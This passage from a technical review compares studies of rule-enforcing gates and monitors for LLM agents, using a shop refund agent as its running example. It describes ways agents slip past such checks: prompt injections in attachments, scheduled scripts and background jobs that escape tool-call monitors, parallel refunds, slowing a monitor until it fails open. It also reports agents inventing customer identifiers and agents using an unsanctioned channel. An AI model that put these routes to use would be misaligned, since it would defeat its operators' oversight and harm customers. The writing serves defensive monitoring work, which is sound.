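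Xiao and colleagues' AgentDojo results show how much fitting rules to a test can matter. Without ContrAgent, 18.0% of attacks succeeded across 22 models. That fell to 5.3% with contracts written without knowledge of the attacks, and to 1.7% with contracts extracted from recordings of the same attacks. They treat the 1.7% figure only as a diagnostic because they had no separate attacks to test those contracts on. They report no similar comparison for R-Judge. A team that writes rules after reading about past incidents should test them on incidents it hasn't read about.

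### Attacks without a malicious tool call

Even the 5.3% depends on information that a shop would rarely have. ContrAgent blocked an action if its target came from a tool's output and was not among the task's legitimate targets, which Xiao and colleagues took partly from AgentDojo's model solutions. A shop has no model solution for a customer's request, but it can at least check a refund against the order and the card used to pay for it.

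Of the attacks that ContrAgent missed, 82% involved no malicious tool call. Some only distracted the agent from its task, and others got it to give the attacker's answer in its reply to the user. At the shop, an agent that abandons a customer's request breaks none of the four rules, because none requires it to finish anything. An agent that repeats an attacker's false account of the refund policy breaks R4, but its tool calls don't show this.

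In the remaining 18%, the attack led to a tool call whose arguments were all legitimate values. At the shop, this would be an approved refund, for the right amount, that the agent issues only because of instructions hidden in an attachment.

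## Does the same monitor work when the model is swapped?

In theory, the same monitor should work after the model is swapped. Ray counts a gate as sound only if the actions it allows obey the rules for every possible stream of proposed actions. A new model may produce streams the old one never did, but the definition already covers them, and no step of the proof depends on what generates the proposals. Xiao and colleagues rely on the same idea when they apply one set of contracts to many models.

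The argument is about the gate, though, and the shop cares about its money. A perfect gate is no use if a payment can go out some other way. Ferrando lists four conditions that together guarantee that the agent's completed actions never break a rule:

- Every effect passes through the gate.
- The gate checks and releases actions one at a time, so it always has the true record of what has already happened.
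- The gate rejects every action that would break a rule.
- A rejected action never takes effect, and neither does one that the gate fails to check.

The gate keeps the record of completed actions acceptable at every step, with any model. At the start, the agent has done nothing, so it has broken no rule. If the gate blocks an action, the record stays the same. The gate releases an action only after checking that the record will still be acceptable with that action added.

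All four conditions are about the software around the model. But the shop usually checks them by watching the old model work, and the old model may never have done anything that would expose a gap.

### Effects that go around the gate

The refund agent has few ways to bypass a gate on its tools unless it can also run code. If it can, the gate receives only a request to run a script, and a new model may routinely use scripts, as GPT-5.6 Sol did for most of its edits.

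*ActPlane* (2026) compares ways of detecting violations in 190 recorded agent sessions. Three systems that evaluate tool calls detected 34% to 40% of the violations, and almost none when the forbidden effect happened inside another program or behind a neutral-looking command. ActPlane detected 77.2%. It enforces rules in the operating system's kernel, the core program that other programs go through to reach files and the network.

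Moving the monitor into the kernel, however, doesn't settle whether it will work with a new model. In *guardscope*, Toyoda, Leung and U (2026) list 15 routes by which an agent's action can take effect, and work out which of them a monitor can check from each position in use today. Five routes escape every monitor outside the kernel. These include a job that the agent hands to a scheduler and a background program that keeps running after the tool call has ended. If a new model scheduled a payment script for midnight, its action would pass the shop's gate before any money moved.

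Toyoda and colleagues then ran 15 scripted actions across four of the routes, without a language model. Checks inside the agent's software, combined with a gateway in front of its tools, covered all seven tool calls, but the other eight actions took effect unchecked. ActPlane's kernel monitor checked seven of those eight actions, but missed one network message and all seven tool calls. A kernel monitor also can't tell which session or tool call an event belongs to, so it would be a poor place to enforce R1. An agent that can run code probably needs monitors at both levels.

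*LEANGUARD* (Sankar, Ganguly and colleagues, 2026) takes a stricter approach. Its gate blocks any tool whose effects it can't determine, including general shell commands. In one set of attack tests, calls to such tools made up 13% of the calls it stopped. Blocking these tools closes the gap, but the agent loses the shell, which is very useful. The shop could more easily keep the payment system's password inside the refund tool, so that no script the agent writes can pay anyone.

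Separating agents from each other can also fail in ways nobody planned for. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) summarises an inquiry in which METR and Redwood Research found that about 1,200 OpenAI agents in separate sandboxes had used an unsanctioned channel.

### Parallel calls, wrong verdicts and failed checks

A model that makes several calls at once can get past a gate designed for one call at a time. The two $120 refunds, for example, each pass a $200 limit when checked separately. Sankar and colleagues record a reservation before the tool runs, so the gate checks the second refund against a total that already includes the first. If the payment system never replies, the reservation stays in place, which keeps a model that retries quickly from getting the same refund paid twice.

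Whether the gate rejects every bad action depends on the formula and the labeller, and a new model can expose a mistake in either. Sankar and colleagues take facts such as an order's owner from the database and never from the conversation, so a model can't get past the gate by asserting that the customer has agreed. But the gate's guarantee doesn't cover the step that records the customer's consent. In their experiments, a separate model call turned the customer's reply into that record, and it sometimes recorded consent wrongly.

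A check can also fail outright. Suppose the code for R2 tests whether a refund is "not over $200", and a new model writes the amount as "two thousand dollars" instead of a number, so the comparison produces an error. If the code treats an error as "false", "over $200" is false, "not over $200" is true, and the refund goes out. Nobody noticed this flaw with the old model because it always wrote digits. Sankar and colleagues' gate distinguishes errors from "false" and blocks the call if any relevant part of the check produces an error.

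Ferrando notes that an operator can set a gate to allow actions when a monitor gives no usable verdict. A new model that makes many more calls could slow the monitor until it times out, and a gate set this way would then allow actions that the monitor hasn't checked. A gate on payments should therefore block by default.

### Live tests

Xiao and colleagues' test of ContrAgent on SOPBench comes closest to a controlled swap. SOPBench has customer-service tasks in seven settings, including a bank, a library and a university. Each setting has a written procedure that permits the customer's goal in some tasks and forbids it in others. Xiao and colleagues used 40 tasks per setting and built their contracts from the procedures. "Success" is the share of permitted tasks that the agent completed, and "safety" is the share of forbidden tasks in which the forbidden thing didn't happen.

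They ran the tests with Gemini 2.5 Flash and then with the weaker Flash-Lite, under the same contracts:

| Set-up | Success, Flash | Safety, Flash | Safety, Flash-Lite |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No procedure and no gate | 91% | 32% | 27% |
| Procedure in the prompt | 64% | 94% | 45% |
| ContrAgent | 90% | 98% | 98% |

With the procedure in the prompt, safety depended on how well the model followed it, and Flash-Lite followed it poorly. ContrAgent's safety didn't change, but its success rate fell from 90% to 68% because the gate, which stops forbidden actions, can't make a weaker model complete permitted ones. With Flash, using a second language model to judge each call also achieved 98% safety, but it blocked so many calls that success fell to 24%.

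ContrAgent scored 100% for safety in six of the settings and 83% in the university setting. Xiao and colleagues attribute the shortfall to the benchmark's scoring, which can't distinguish a permitted change the agent made there from the forbidden one.

This swap went from a stronger model to a weaker one, and most upgrades go the other way. A stronger model should follow a prompt better, which would narrow the gate's advantage, but the advantage doesn't seem to have disappeared yet. *AgentPolicyForge* (2026) reports that Claude Sonnet 5 almost always allowed a violation when it didn't have the policy. With the policy in its prompt, the rate was still 14.8% on familiar kinds of cases and 13.2% on unfamiliar ones.

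Sankar and colleagues provide a second live test, with five open models from two successive releases. They used two benchmarks. In τ²-bench, the successor to τ-bench, agents handle customer-service requests. In DTap, attackers try to make agents misbehave. For each benchmark, the gate's policy stayed the same for all five models:

| Model | Direct attacks that succeeded on DTap, without → with the gate | Tasks completed on τ²-bench, without → with the gate |
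| --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3.5-0.8B | 46.7% → 3.3% | 48.9% → 45.3% |
| Qwen3.5-2B | 53.1% → 3.4% | 68.3% → 72.7% |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 71.6% → 7.5% | 83.8% → 82.4% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 74.4% → 11.0% | 84.9% → 83.1% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 40.3% → 3.7% | 77.7% → 71.2% |

On τ²-bench, the unguarded agents carried out at least 33 calls that the policy forbids. With the gate, none of the five models carried out any. Agent-C likewise brought all five of its models to full compliance.

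The attack figures still vary by a factor of three, because an attack can succeed without a forbidden call. Some attacks do their harm through the agent's reply, for example by making a medical agent ignore an allergy. In customer service and travel, attacks of this kind succeeded in 41.0% of unguarded episodes and 30.2% of guarded ones. The DTap results also overstate how well the gate works, because its policy there let agents read data but not change anything. Completion of harmless tasks fell from 53.1% to 12.5%. A shop has to let its agent pay refunds, which gives an attacker more actions to exploit.

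*Reason Less, Verify More* (2026) reports that a better model, GPT-5.2, still tried to make changes that the policy forbids. Simple coded gates first tested on a cheaper agent raised GPT-5.2's task success from 61.2% to 71.6%. The paper describes this result as suggestive, since nobody has repeated it.

### The same contracts on recordings from 23 models

Live tests with many models are expensive, so Xiao and colleagues also checked existing recordings from 23 models against the SOPBench contracts. The contracts rarely flagged safe recordings. The false-block rate was below 1% for 19 of the models and highest for Llama 3.1 8B, at 4.5%.

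The share of unsafe recordings that the contracts caught was much less stable, ranging from 54.7% for Gemini 2.5 Flash to 100% for GPT-5 and o1. But GPT-5 had only 14 unsafe recordings and o1 had three, so their true rates could be as low as about 77% and 29%. The Gemini 2.5 Flash figure is more reliable because it is based on 95 unsafe recordings. Chance can't explain the gap between it and the 74.3% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which had 417.

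The data include several pairs of successive versions, which come closer to real upgrades. The last column follows from the other two.

| Older → newer model | Unsafe recordings | Share caught | Number missed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o → GPT-4.1 | 322 → 179 | 74.2% → 63.7% | 83 → 65 |
| GPT-4o mini → GPT-4.1 mini | 299 → 220 | 77.3% → 66.4% | 68 → 74 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet → Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 417 → 240 | 74.3% → 71.7% | 107 → 68 |
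| Gemini 2.0 Flash → Gemini 2.5 Flash | 420 → 95 | 81.0% → 54.7% | 80 → 43 |

In each pair, the contracts caught a smaller share of the newer model's violations, although the change for Claude is small enough to be chance. The newer models also broke the rules less often, so if the samples were of similar size, the number of missed violations fell in three of the four pairs. An operator could therefore conclude either that the monitor had become worse or that things had improved, depending on whether they looked at the share caught or the number missed.

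Xiao and colleagues conclude that their system's behaviour doesn't depend on the model. This holds for its verdict on any given trace, but the share of violations it catches, which is the number most operators would want, does depend on the model.

### Why the share caught changes when the monitor doesn't

Xiao and colleagues attribute the missed violations to missing contracts rather than bad labelling, because some kinds of violation had no rule to catch them. When they corrected every labelling error in the predicate that mattered most, the overall share caught rose only from 75.1% to 75.4%. They also report that rules about values and thresholds accounted for at least 74% of the catches for every model.

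An invented example shows how these two facts could produce the spread. Suppose the shop's rules catch 90% of violations that exceed a limit, but only 40% of those that do things in the wrong order, because nobody wrote rules for some of the orderings. The old model's violations are 80% about limits and 20% about order. The rules catch

0.8 × 90% + 0.2 × 40% = 80%

of them. The new model is better with numbers, so only 30% of its violations are about limits and 70% are about order. Now the rules catch

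0.3 × 90% + 0.7 × 40% = 55%.

The monitor catches each kind of violation at the same rate as before, but the new model commits more of the kind that the monitor was already bad at catching. A single catch rate measured on one model therefore can't be carried over to another. Separate rates for each kind of violation are more likely to carry over, though they could also change if the new model breaks the ordering rules in ways that the old one didn't.

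Xiao and colleagues don't break down each model's violations by kind, so this is a likely explanation of their spread and not a proven one. But their work on τ²-bench shows that models do differ greatly in which rules they break. They took 37 rules from the benchmark's policy documents, all of which code can check from tool names, arguments and the order of calls, and replayed them over 4,464 recordings. The table gives the share of tasks in which a model broke none of the rules in any of four attempts:

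| Model | Retail | Airline | Telecom |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 88.6% | 42.0% | 16.7% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 23.7% | 14.0% | 2.6% |
| o4-mini | 92.1% | 64.0% | 14.9% |

Claude scored zero almost entirely because it broke one rule, which forbids the agent to write to the customer and call a tool in the same turn. Claude did this in 97% to 99% of the recordings in which it reached the right final result. Without that rule, the share of tasks in which it reached the right result and kept the rules on all four attempts rises from zero to 59%, 26% and 19%. The other models broke different rules. In telecom, for example, o4-mini acted before looking up the customer's data usage in 46% of its otherwise successful recordings.

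If a company switched from GPT-4.1 to Claude 3.7 and kept these rules, nearly every session would set off an alarm, and every alarm would be correct. Whether the violations mattered would depend on why someone wrote the rule about mixing messages and tool calls. The more serious danger is that staff would start ignoring the alarms and miss one about an unapproved refund.

### The same pattern with planted instructions

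Kekatos and colleagues found a similar spread with their five approval rules. On AgentDojo recordings from 22 undefended models, the unchanged rules flagged between 48.4% and 91.7% of successful attacks and between 16.7% and 34.8% of harmless runs.

The mix of tasks could explain the difference between models. For GPT-4o alone, the share of attacks that the rules flagged differed more between banking and travel than it did between models. The rules will therefore appear to work far better on a model for which most successful attacks are in banking than on one for which most are in travel.

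Their narrower rule, which flags only payments to unknown payees, can never flag more harmless banking runs than the general payment rule. This holds for any model, because the general rule flags every payment that the narrower one does. The narrower rule flagged fewer harmless runs for 20 of the 22 models and the same number for the other two. The size of the improvement depended on the model, ranging from 0 to 24 percentage points.

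In Xiao and colleagues' AgentDojo replay, the contracts written without knowledge of the attacks cut the overall attack success rate by about 70%, to 5.3%. For GPT-4o, under AgentDojo's main attack, they cut it by about 77%, from 47.7% to 11.1%. That is still about twice the overall rate, because GPT-4o was so easy to fool. How much harm gets past a monitor depends partly on how often the model attempts harmful actions.

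With a classifier that looks for planted instructions, attacks on GPT-4o succeeded 8.0% of the time, less often than with the contracts. But the agent completed only 41.9% of harmless tasks with the classifier, against 71.8% with the contracts. The contracts' figures all come from replay, which counts an attack as stopped at the first block, whereas a live agent might try again by another route.

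### Why 98% live and 55% in replay?

ContrAgent's results with Gemini 2.5 Flash were among the best in one SOPBench test and the worst in the other. It kept the model safe in 98% of forbidden tasks during live runs, but caught only 54.7% of the model's unsafe recorded runs.

Part of the gap comes from what each figure counts. Live safety covers every forbidden task, including those in which the agent never does anything wrong, and Flash was safe in 32% of these with no gate at all. The replay figure covers only recordings that were unsafe. If a gate caught 54.7% of the violations in the remaining 68% of tasks, live safety would be

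32% + 0.547 × 68% ≈ 69%.

That is still far below 98%, which required the gate to stop about 97% of the violations that would otherwise have happened (66 of 68 points). The two tests must therefore have involved different violations or given the contracts different information.

If both tests used the same library, the missing contracts that Xiao and colleagues blame for the low replay figures can't alone explain the difference. The recorded agents may have had the procedure in their prompts. If so, they would have avoided the obvious violations, and the ones left in the recordings would be those that are also hard for the rules to catch. The unguarded agent in the live test had no procedure, so most of what the gate had to stop may have been easy to catch. If this guess is right, then the better a new model follows its instructions, the more its remaining violations will resemble those in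 the recordings, and the less the 98% will apply.

### How close this comes to a real upgrade

Xiao and Liu, who built ContrAgent with a third researcher, work at Sponsio Labs, and ContrAgent is built from the company's open-source monitoring software. Sponsio advertises its contracts as "unbreakable", so they have an interest in good results. Their code is public, and Sankar and colleagues, at other institutions, reached the same central result with a different gate. The published tables also include the unflattering replay figures, which is somewhat reassuring.

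The age of the models is a bigger limitation. The newest model named in ContrAgent's tests is GPT-5, from August 2025, and AgentDojo's recordings of GPT-4o use a May 2024 version. Sankar and colleagues used newer models, but only from one family and none larger than 27 billion parameters. Current commercial models run longer tasks and write more of their own code, which gives them more opportunities to bypass a gate on tool calls.

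All of these studies also compare models side by side on the same tasks. In a real upgrade, the shop may also rewrite the prompt, the provider may change a tool, and customers may learn what the new agent will agree to. No published study appears to have followed one monitored agent through a series of such upgrades. The closest is *Persona Guardrail* (2026), which describes a system for agents in commercial use. The system tests each new version of an agent's guardrail policy on a sample of real traffic without affecting users, and a person must approve the version before it goes live. But the versions differ in their rules, not in the underlying model.

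## What happens to the agent's work when a monitor blocks it?

A monitor can block an action, but the agent's next step depends on the model. If the monitor blocks a refund that lacks approval, the model may ask a supervisor for approval, propose the same refund again, or tell the customer that nothing can be done. This is why two Gemini models were equally safe under ContrAgent, but the weaker one completed far fewer permitted tasks. The share of bad actions that a monitor blocks therefore doesn't show how many customers still get their refunds.

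### Safe success

The safe success rate, which Kamath and colleagues used to test Agent-C, combines task completion and rule-keeping in one figure. Sah, Sah and colleagues (2026), in *The Verifier Tax*, calculate it over *n* tasks as

SSR = (1/n) Σ Rᵢ (1 − Vᵢ)

Rᵢ is 1 if task *i* ends with the right result and 0 if not. Vᵢ is 1 if the agent breaks a rule during the task and 0 if not. A task is an unsafe success if it ends with the right result but the agent breaks a rule.

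A blocked attempt shouldn't count as a broken rule, because then a monitor could never improve the score by blocking. *AutoOntologyBench* (2026) logs a rejected request but counts a violation only if the forbidden change took effect.

Suppose 100 customers are each owed a refund. Without a gate, the agent pays 70 of them the right amount, but it pays 20 of those 70 before anyone approves the refund. The other 30 requests fail for unrelated reasons. The shop then adds a gate for R1.

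| | Right result | Right result, no rule broken |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No gate | 70% | 50% |
| Gate; after a block, the agent gets approval in 15 of the 20 cases | 65% | 65% |
| Gate; the agent always gives up after a block | 50% | 50% |
| Gate; the agent always gives up, and 5 of the blocks are extra, false ones | 45% | 45% |

The gate stops every unapproved refund in the last three rows, so its record would look perfect in each if only blocked actions were reported. A correct block can't lower the safe success rate, because the session would have broken a rule without it. False blocks and side effects, such as using up the agent's time, can lower the rate.

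### 94% of violations stopped, under 5% of tasks done safely

Sah and colleagues ran 2,970 customer-service sessions on τ-bench with two open models, GPT-OSS-20B and GLM-4-9B. In the simplest version, the agent's calls took effect immediately. In the strictest version, the same model planned the next step, proposed an action, and checked that action against the written policy. If the action failed the check, the model received the criticism and tried again, up to three times.

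The check intercepted up to 94% of non-compliant actions, but safe success stayed below 5%:

| Model and setting | Right result, without → with the check | Safe success, without → with the check | Tokens used |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-OSS-20B, airline | 22.7% → 23.3% | 0.0% → 0.0% | 2.8 times as many |
| GPT-OSS-20B, retail | 21.2% → 21.5% | 0.0% → 0.6% | 2.6 times as many |
| GLM-4-9B, airline | 28.7% → 25.3% | 0.7% → 4.7% | 2.2 times as many |
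| GLM-4-9B, retail | 4.9% → 5.5% | 2.6% → 2.9% | 2.0 times as many |

Sah and colleagues call the overhead the "verifier tax", though part of it comes from the planning step. Dantas and colleagues list the finding as "enforcement reduces SSR" and rate its certainty as very low because it rests on one study. The table doesn't support that wording, since safe success was already close to zero without the check and rose slightly with it in three of the four rows.

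It was so low mainly because the agents made up identifiers. In one retail session, a customer refused to give identifying details, so GPT-OSS-20B looked up "John Doe" with the ZIP code 12345. The database accepted this, and the agent changed the delivery address. GPT-OSS-20B made up identifiers like these in 93.7% of its retail sessions.

The 94% can't include these inventions, because the check would have had to reject roughly 5,000 proposals in GPT-OSS-20B's retail sessions alone, and it stepped in only about 2,400 times in the whole study. It probably missed them because its prompt told the model to approve every tool that searches for a customer. The check was therefore good at catching some violations but missed almost all of the most common kind. Sah and colleagues recommend adding code that accepts an identifier only if it came from the customer or an earlier tool result, which would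 catch many of these inventions.

By one count, the agent looped or stalled after nearly 85% of interventions instead of finding a safe way to finish. It rarely got stuck on one proposal, however. Over 95% of rejections were followed by a proposal that passed, and only 28 sessions had three rejections in a row. In those sessions, the reason for rejection was the same each time, so more retries would probably not have helped. Sessions with a rejection and no tool error ended with the right result 18.7% of the time, compared with 21.3% for sessions with neither. The blocks therefore explain little of the failure, since these agents did poorly at the tasks even without them.

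Some sessions recovered. In one, a customer wanted a full refund on a ticket and insisted that the booking was ten hours old. The agent was about to agree, but the check found that the booking was more than 24 hours old and not refundable. The agent explained this, held its position when the customer objected, and handed the case to a person, which was the right result.

### When a block rescues the task

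In *Reason Less, Verify More*, the checks were four short programs that read the airline's database before the agent changed it. They tested whether a booking was eligible for cancellation, whether a baggage change was allowed, whether the agent was altering the number of passengers, and whether it had read a record before changing it. When a check failed, it returned a reason to the agent.

The airline tools in τ²-bench carry out any well-formed request, even one the policy forbids. In 78% of GPT-4o mini's failures without the gates, the database ended up wrong but no tool reported an error. With the gates, the share of tasks with the right result rose from 29.6% to 42.0%. A second experiment with new random seeds and three times as many runs gave almost the same gain, from 30.8% to 43.1%. The share of tasks that the agent got right on all five attempts rose from 8% to 26%.

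Most of the gain came from the 26 tasks in which a gate blocked a call, where success rose from 13.8% to 33.1%. On the other 24 tasks, success rose by 5 points, which could be chance.

Blocking helps when the forbidden change would have ruined the result. In one task, the customer gives false information to obtain a cancellation. The right result is to leave the booking alone, so once the gate blocks the cancellation, the agent has little left to do. The gated agents succeeded in all 16 attempts, and the ungated ones in at most 1 of 16. Blocking a refund that only lacks an approval doesn't complete the task, because the customer is owed the money and the agent still has to get the approval. On another task, the gate repeatedly blocked GPT-4o mini, which never found a permitted plan and failed all five times.

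*NOMOS* (2026) also reports higher success with a gate on the airline tasks, and no loss on tasks where the gate never blocked anything. Neither study found a gain on retail tasks, where many tools already reject forbidden changes themselves.

The two sets of airline results differ in several ways:

| | Sah and colleagues | *Reason Less, Verify More* |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Agent's model | GPT-OSS-20B, GLM-4-9B | GPT-4o mini, GPT-5.2 |
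| What checks the call | The agent's own model, with the policy in its prompt | Code that reads the database |
| Message after a block | The checking model's criticism | A fixed reason from the gate |
| After three rejections in a row | The last proposal goes through | The gate keeps blocking |
| Change in tasks with the right result | +0.6 and −3.4 points | +12.4 and +10.4 points |

The choice of rules is probably the main reason for the difference. The code checked facts that decided whether the task succeeded, while the model's check let through the invented identifiers, which often led to the right result by a forbidden route. The agents' ability is unlikely to explain the difference, because GLM-4-9B and GPT-4o mini had nearly the same success rate without a gate, although on different versions of the benchmark. The turn limit doesn't explain it either. When Sah and colleagues doubled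 GPT-OSS-20B's limit in retail from 15 turns to 30, success rose by only 2 points, and raising the limit further didn't help.

Even coded gates need checking one at a time. The cancellation gate blocked 161 calls, all correctly, and provided nearly all the gain, but 40 of the baggage gate's 42 blocks were wrong. With GPT-5.2, the same gates raised average success, but on three tasks where they blocked calls, the model did worse than it did without them.

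### Attacks that succeeded only with the gate

Ray tested the effect of blocking by running the same tasks with and without a gate. The gate was a language model that scored the risk of each call and blocked those above a threshold. The agent was a small open model, Qwen2.5 7B, which worked through 949 AgentDojo sessions containing planted instructions.

| Gate | Calls blocked | Attacks that succeeded | Tasks completed |
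| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 0% | 4.7% | 25.4% |
| 3B judge, threshold 0.5 | 78% | 0.4% | 18.0% |
| 7B judge, threshold 0.7 | 12% | 3.2% | 24.3% |

The 3B judge stopped most attacks because it blocked most calls of any kind. On the office tasks, where no attack succeeded even without a gate, it blocked 85% of calls and cut task completion from 26.4% to 16.3%.

Ray then reran 389 sessions and compared them in pairs. With the 3B judge, 34 attacks succeeded only without the gate and 5 succeeded only with it. With the 7B judge, the numbers were 29 and 22. Ray's explanation is that a block makes the agent take different steps, which may expose it to a different attack. For instance, if a gate stopped the shop's agent from looking up an order, the agent might open the customer's attachment instead and find the instructions planted there.

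Some of these mismatches are probably noise. Without a gate, 45 attacks succeeded in the first run of these sessions and 38 in the second, so the agent's behaviour varied between runs even when nothing was blocked. Ray didn't report a paired comparison of two ungated runs, which would have shown how many mismatches to expect from chance.

### Why recordings can't settle the cost

Ray also proves that you generally can't use recordings made without a gate to predict how much a gate will harm the agent's work. The proof compares two imaginary agents that take two steps each. The checker gives every proposal the same risk score, so it can't distinguish forbidden proposals from harmless ones. One in ten of each agent's first proposals is forbidden. If the gate allows the first proposal, the second is always harmless, so recordings of the two agents look alike.

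Agents A and B differ only after a block. Agent A then always proposes something harmless, while half of agent B's next proposals are forbidden. To rule out every violation by agent A, the gate only has to block the first proposal in each session, which stops 0.9 permitted actions per session. For agent B, it also has to block the second proposal, which stops another 0.5, for a total of 1.4. The recordings are the same for both agents, so no calculation from them can give 0.9 for agent A and 1.4 for agent B.

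The shop has the same problem even if its gate never makes a mistake. Two models may each try an unapproved refund in 2% of recorded sessions, but one requests approval after a block and the other abandons the task. Replaying old sessions can show how often the gate would have blocked the agent, but not what the agent would have done next. A new model therefore has to run with the gate switched on before anyone can know how the blocks affect its work.

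The drop in task success seems to vary a lot between models. *Permission Denied* (2026) reports on coding agents under enforced security policies based on US government standards. The researchers first confirmed that 82 of the 89 tasks could still be solved under the policy. On a reduced set of tasks, the success rate fell by 2.4 points for Grok 4.5 and 13.5 points for Claude Sonnet 5.

### Attempts and effects

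A gate has to leave blocked proposals out of the trace it checks, or it would keep blocking a refund even after a supervisor had approved it. Ferrando describes this as a distinction between attempts and effects. A blocked refund request is an attempt and belongs in the audit record, but it had no effect because no money moved. A recoverable gate checks whether the current request would be acceptable given what has actually happened. A shop might still want a gate that stops everything after one bad request, for example if it suspects an attack, but it should choose that behavior deliberately.

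Resetting the monitor after each block erases history that the rules need. If the supervisor has approved order 1182 and the agent mistakenly tries to refund order 1183, a reset would delete the valid approval. The effect on R2 would be worse, because a customer's daily total would go back to zero and the agent could pay another $200.

Blocked requests can also use up a rule's time limit. Under Ferrando's six-step limit on approvals, each request counts as a step even if the gate blocks it, so two forbidden requests can make an approval expire before the agent makes the permitted request. A new model that retries more often would lose more approvals this way.

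### What to tell the agent

A bare refusal often leaves an agent stuck. *MENTOR* (2026), which describes a competing tool, reports a test in which AgentSpec blocked a request for a business-class seat in 13 of 20 runs without suggesting an alternative. In 5 runs, the agent booked no flight. DynaGuard explained its blocks, but its judge model had no access to earlier blocked calls, so agents often repeated a call and received the same explanation.

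Zheng, Long and colleagues (2026), in *Stale Does Not Mean Unsafe*, measured how much the wording of a refusal matters. Their agents managed computer systems, with actions such as deleting files or granting access. In each case, a record had changed after the agent read it, so the planned action was no longer safe and every retry would be wrong. Four small open models received four different messages:

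| Message after the block | Retried anyway, all models | Lowest and highest model |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The record has changed, with a possibly outdated copy | 48.2% | 21.8% and 96.5% |
| The record has changed, with the current version | 26.6% | 1.2% and 86.7% |
| A condition for the action failed, with the current version | 5.2% | 0.0% and 13.3% |
| Which condition failed, and the value found | 1.6% | 0.0% and 4.6% |

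The gate blocks retries regardless of the message, so the wording affects how much effort the agent wastes but not safety. Results vary greatly between models for the vaguer messages and only slightly for the most specific one, which suggests that a specific message would also be more likely to remain effective after a model upgrade. However, an agent that gives up scores as well on this measure as one that finds another way to help.

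The message may also have to name the next step for the agent to finish the task. *MCP Error Messages Written for Developers Hurt the Most Capable Agents Most* (2026) tested five models on several kinds of failure. When the agent lacked a permission and the message gave only the cause, the agent ended its turn without fixing the problem in at least 89% of trials. "Please re-authorize to continue" raised recovery to 28%, and naming the login tool raised it to 53%. So for R1, the gate's message should name the tool that requests an approval.

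The step a message names has to be one the agent can take. Some messages told agents to run a terminal command, advice meant for human developers, and removing it raised recovery by 37.5 points on average. As the paper's title indicates, such messages harmed the most capable agents most, so wording that did little harm with an old model could mislead a more capable replacement.

Agents sometimes keep making mistakes even after a clear refusal message. In *What Stops a Small Language Model From Driving a Database Agent* (2026), a refusal listed the missing fields, but one model sent the same faulty call four more times, and another tried four new faulty versions.

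### Changing the action or calling a person

The monitoring software can supply a permitted action instead of leaving the repair to the agent. *MENTOR* suggests an exact call, either a corrected version of the blocked one or a step that has to come first. The gate built by Sankar and colleagues looks for an edit to the agent's call that keeps the user's intention, and proves that the edited call obeys the policy. One of TRAC's interventions is to choose among several actions that the model proposes.

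Substitution depends less on the model's ability to recover than blocking does, but the replacement can itself violate the specification. Ferrando's proof that a gate prevents violations covers only allowing and blocking, so the gate must also check the replacement. Even a permitted replacement can be wrong for the customer. If the agent proposes a $250 refund, a gate could satisfy R2 by cutting it to $200, leaving the customer $50 short with no explanation. Replacing an unapproved refund with a request for approval is much safer because it moves no money.

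The last option is to escalate to a person. In *GuardianAgentBench* (2026), the agent can revise a faulty call up to a set number of times. After that, the gate blocks the call permanently and sends a person the whole history, including the earlier feedback. This is a better default for payments than letting the last proposal through, as Sah and colleagues did to keep their sessions going. The person can still make a mistake, and Ray proves nothing about that case, treating escalation as safe only if the person always chooses a permitted action.

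Escalation also gives staff more work when a model recovers poorly from blocks. Suppose the shop handles 1,000 sessions a day and the old model fails to recover from a block in 5 of them. If a new model fails in 50, the supervisors have ten times as many cases to review, even though the rules and the gate haven't changed.

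## What must be checked again at each model upgrade?

A model upgrade can have effects beyond extra cases for supervisors, even when the gate stays the same. At each upgrade, the shop has to find out which parts of its monitoring depend on evidence about a model it no longer uses. The answer depends on whether the new model goes into the agent or the labeller.

| Part | New model in the agent | New model in the labeller |
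| --- | --- | --- |
| Formulas | Keep | Keep |
| Code predicates | Keep, but test them on the new model's calls | Keep |
| Labelling model | Measure its accuracy on the new agent's messages | Measure its accuracy on stored messages |
| Thresholds | Recalibrate on the new agent's violations, and check limits counted in steps | Recalibrate on stored messages with known answers |
| Learned predictors, such as ProbGuard's | Relearn from new runs | Relabel the old runs and relearn, if the predictor uses this labeller |
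| Drift baselines | Record again | Relabel, if the baseline uses this labeller |
| Tool coverage | Check again | Keep |
| Response to blocks | Run the agent with the gate on | Run it again if the gate now blocks different messages |

A formula marked "keep" may still have been wrong from the start. For example, the shop may not notice R1's loophole until a new model pays two refunds on one approval. Code predicates can have similar unnoticed flaws. In a trial, the shop should look for calls that produce errors or match no predicate. The payment company's statement will show whether any payment bypassed the gate.

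A new agent model changes the messages, so the shop needs new messages to test an old labeller on it. A new labelling model changes the verdicts on the messages, so the shop can test it almost entirely on messages it already has. The shop should also avoid upgrading both at once, because if reported violations of R4 then doubled, nobody would know whether the agent had got worse or the labeller had got stricter.

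### When the labelling model changes

A newer model can be a more lenient judge, though people often expect a stricter one. *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (Zhang and Yang, 2026) compared how successive versions of three open models scored the same research proposals. Qwen 3.6 was more lenient than Qwen 3.5 by about a third of a standard deviation. Gemma 4 was stricter than Gemma 3 on specially constructed examples, but on ordinary proposals the difference could have been chance. Mistral Small 3.2 gave the same score to 93% of the proposals, and 59% of the proposals in the top 30% changed from the previous version. It still wrote comments specific to each proposal, so someone who read only the comments would have noticed nothing wrong.

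Suppose the shop's labeller scores each message from 0 to 100 for how likely it is to misstate the refund policy, and the gate blocks anything above 70. Zhang and Yang's three kinds of change would then have different remedies:

| Change in the scores | Effect on the gate | Remedy |
| --- | --- | --- |
| All scores move up or down together | It blocks too much or too little | Set a new threshold |
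| Some messages swap places | No threshold reproduces the old verdicts | Keep the old labeller, or rescore everything with the new one |
| Nearly all messages get the same score | It blocks almost everything or almost nothing | Don't use the new labeller |

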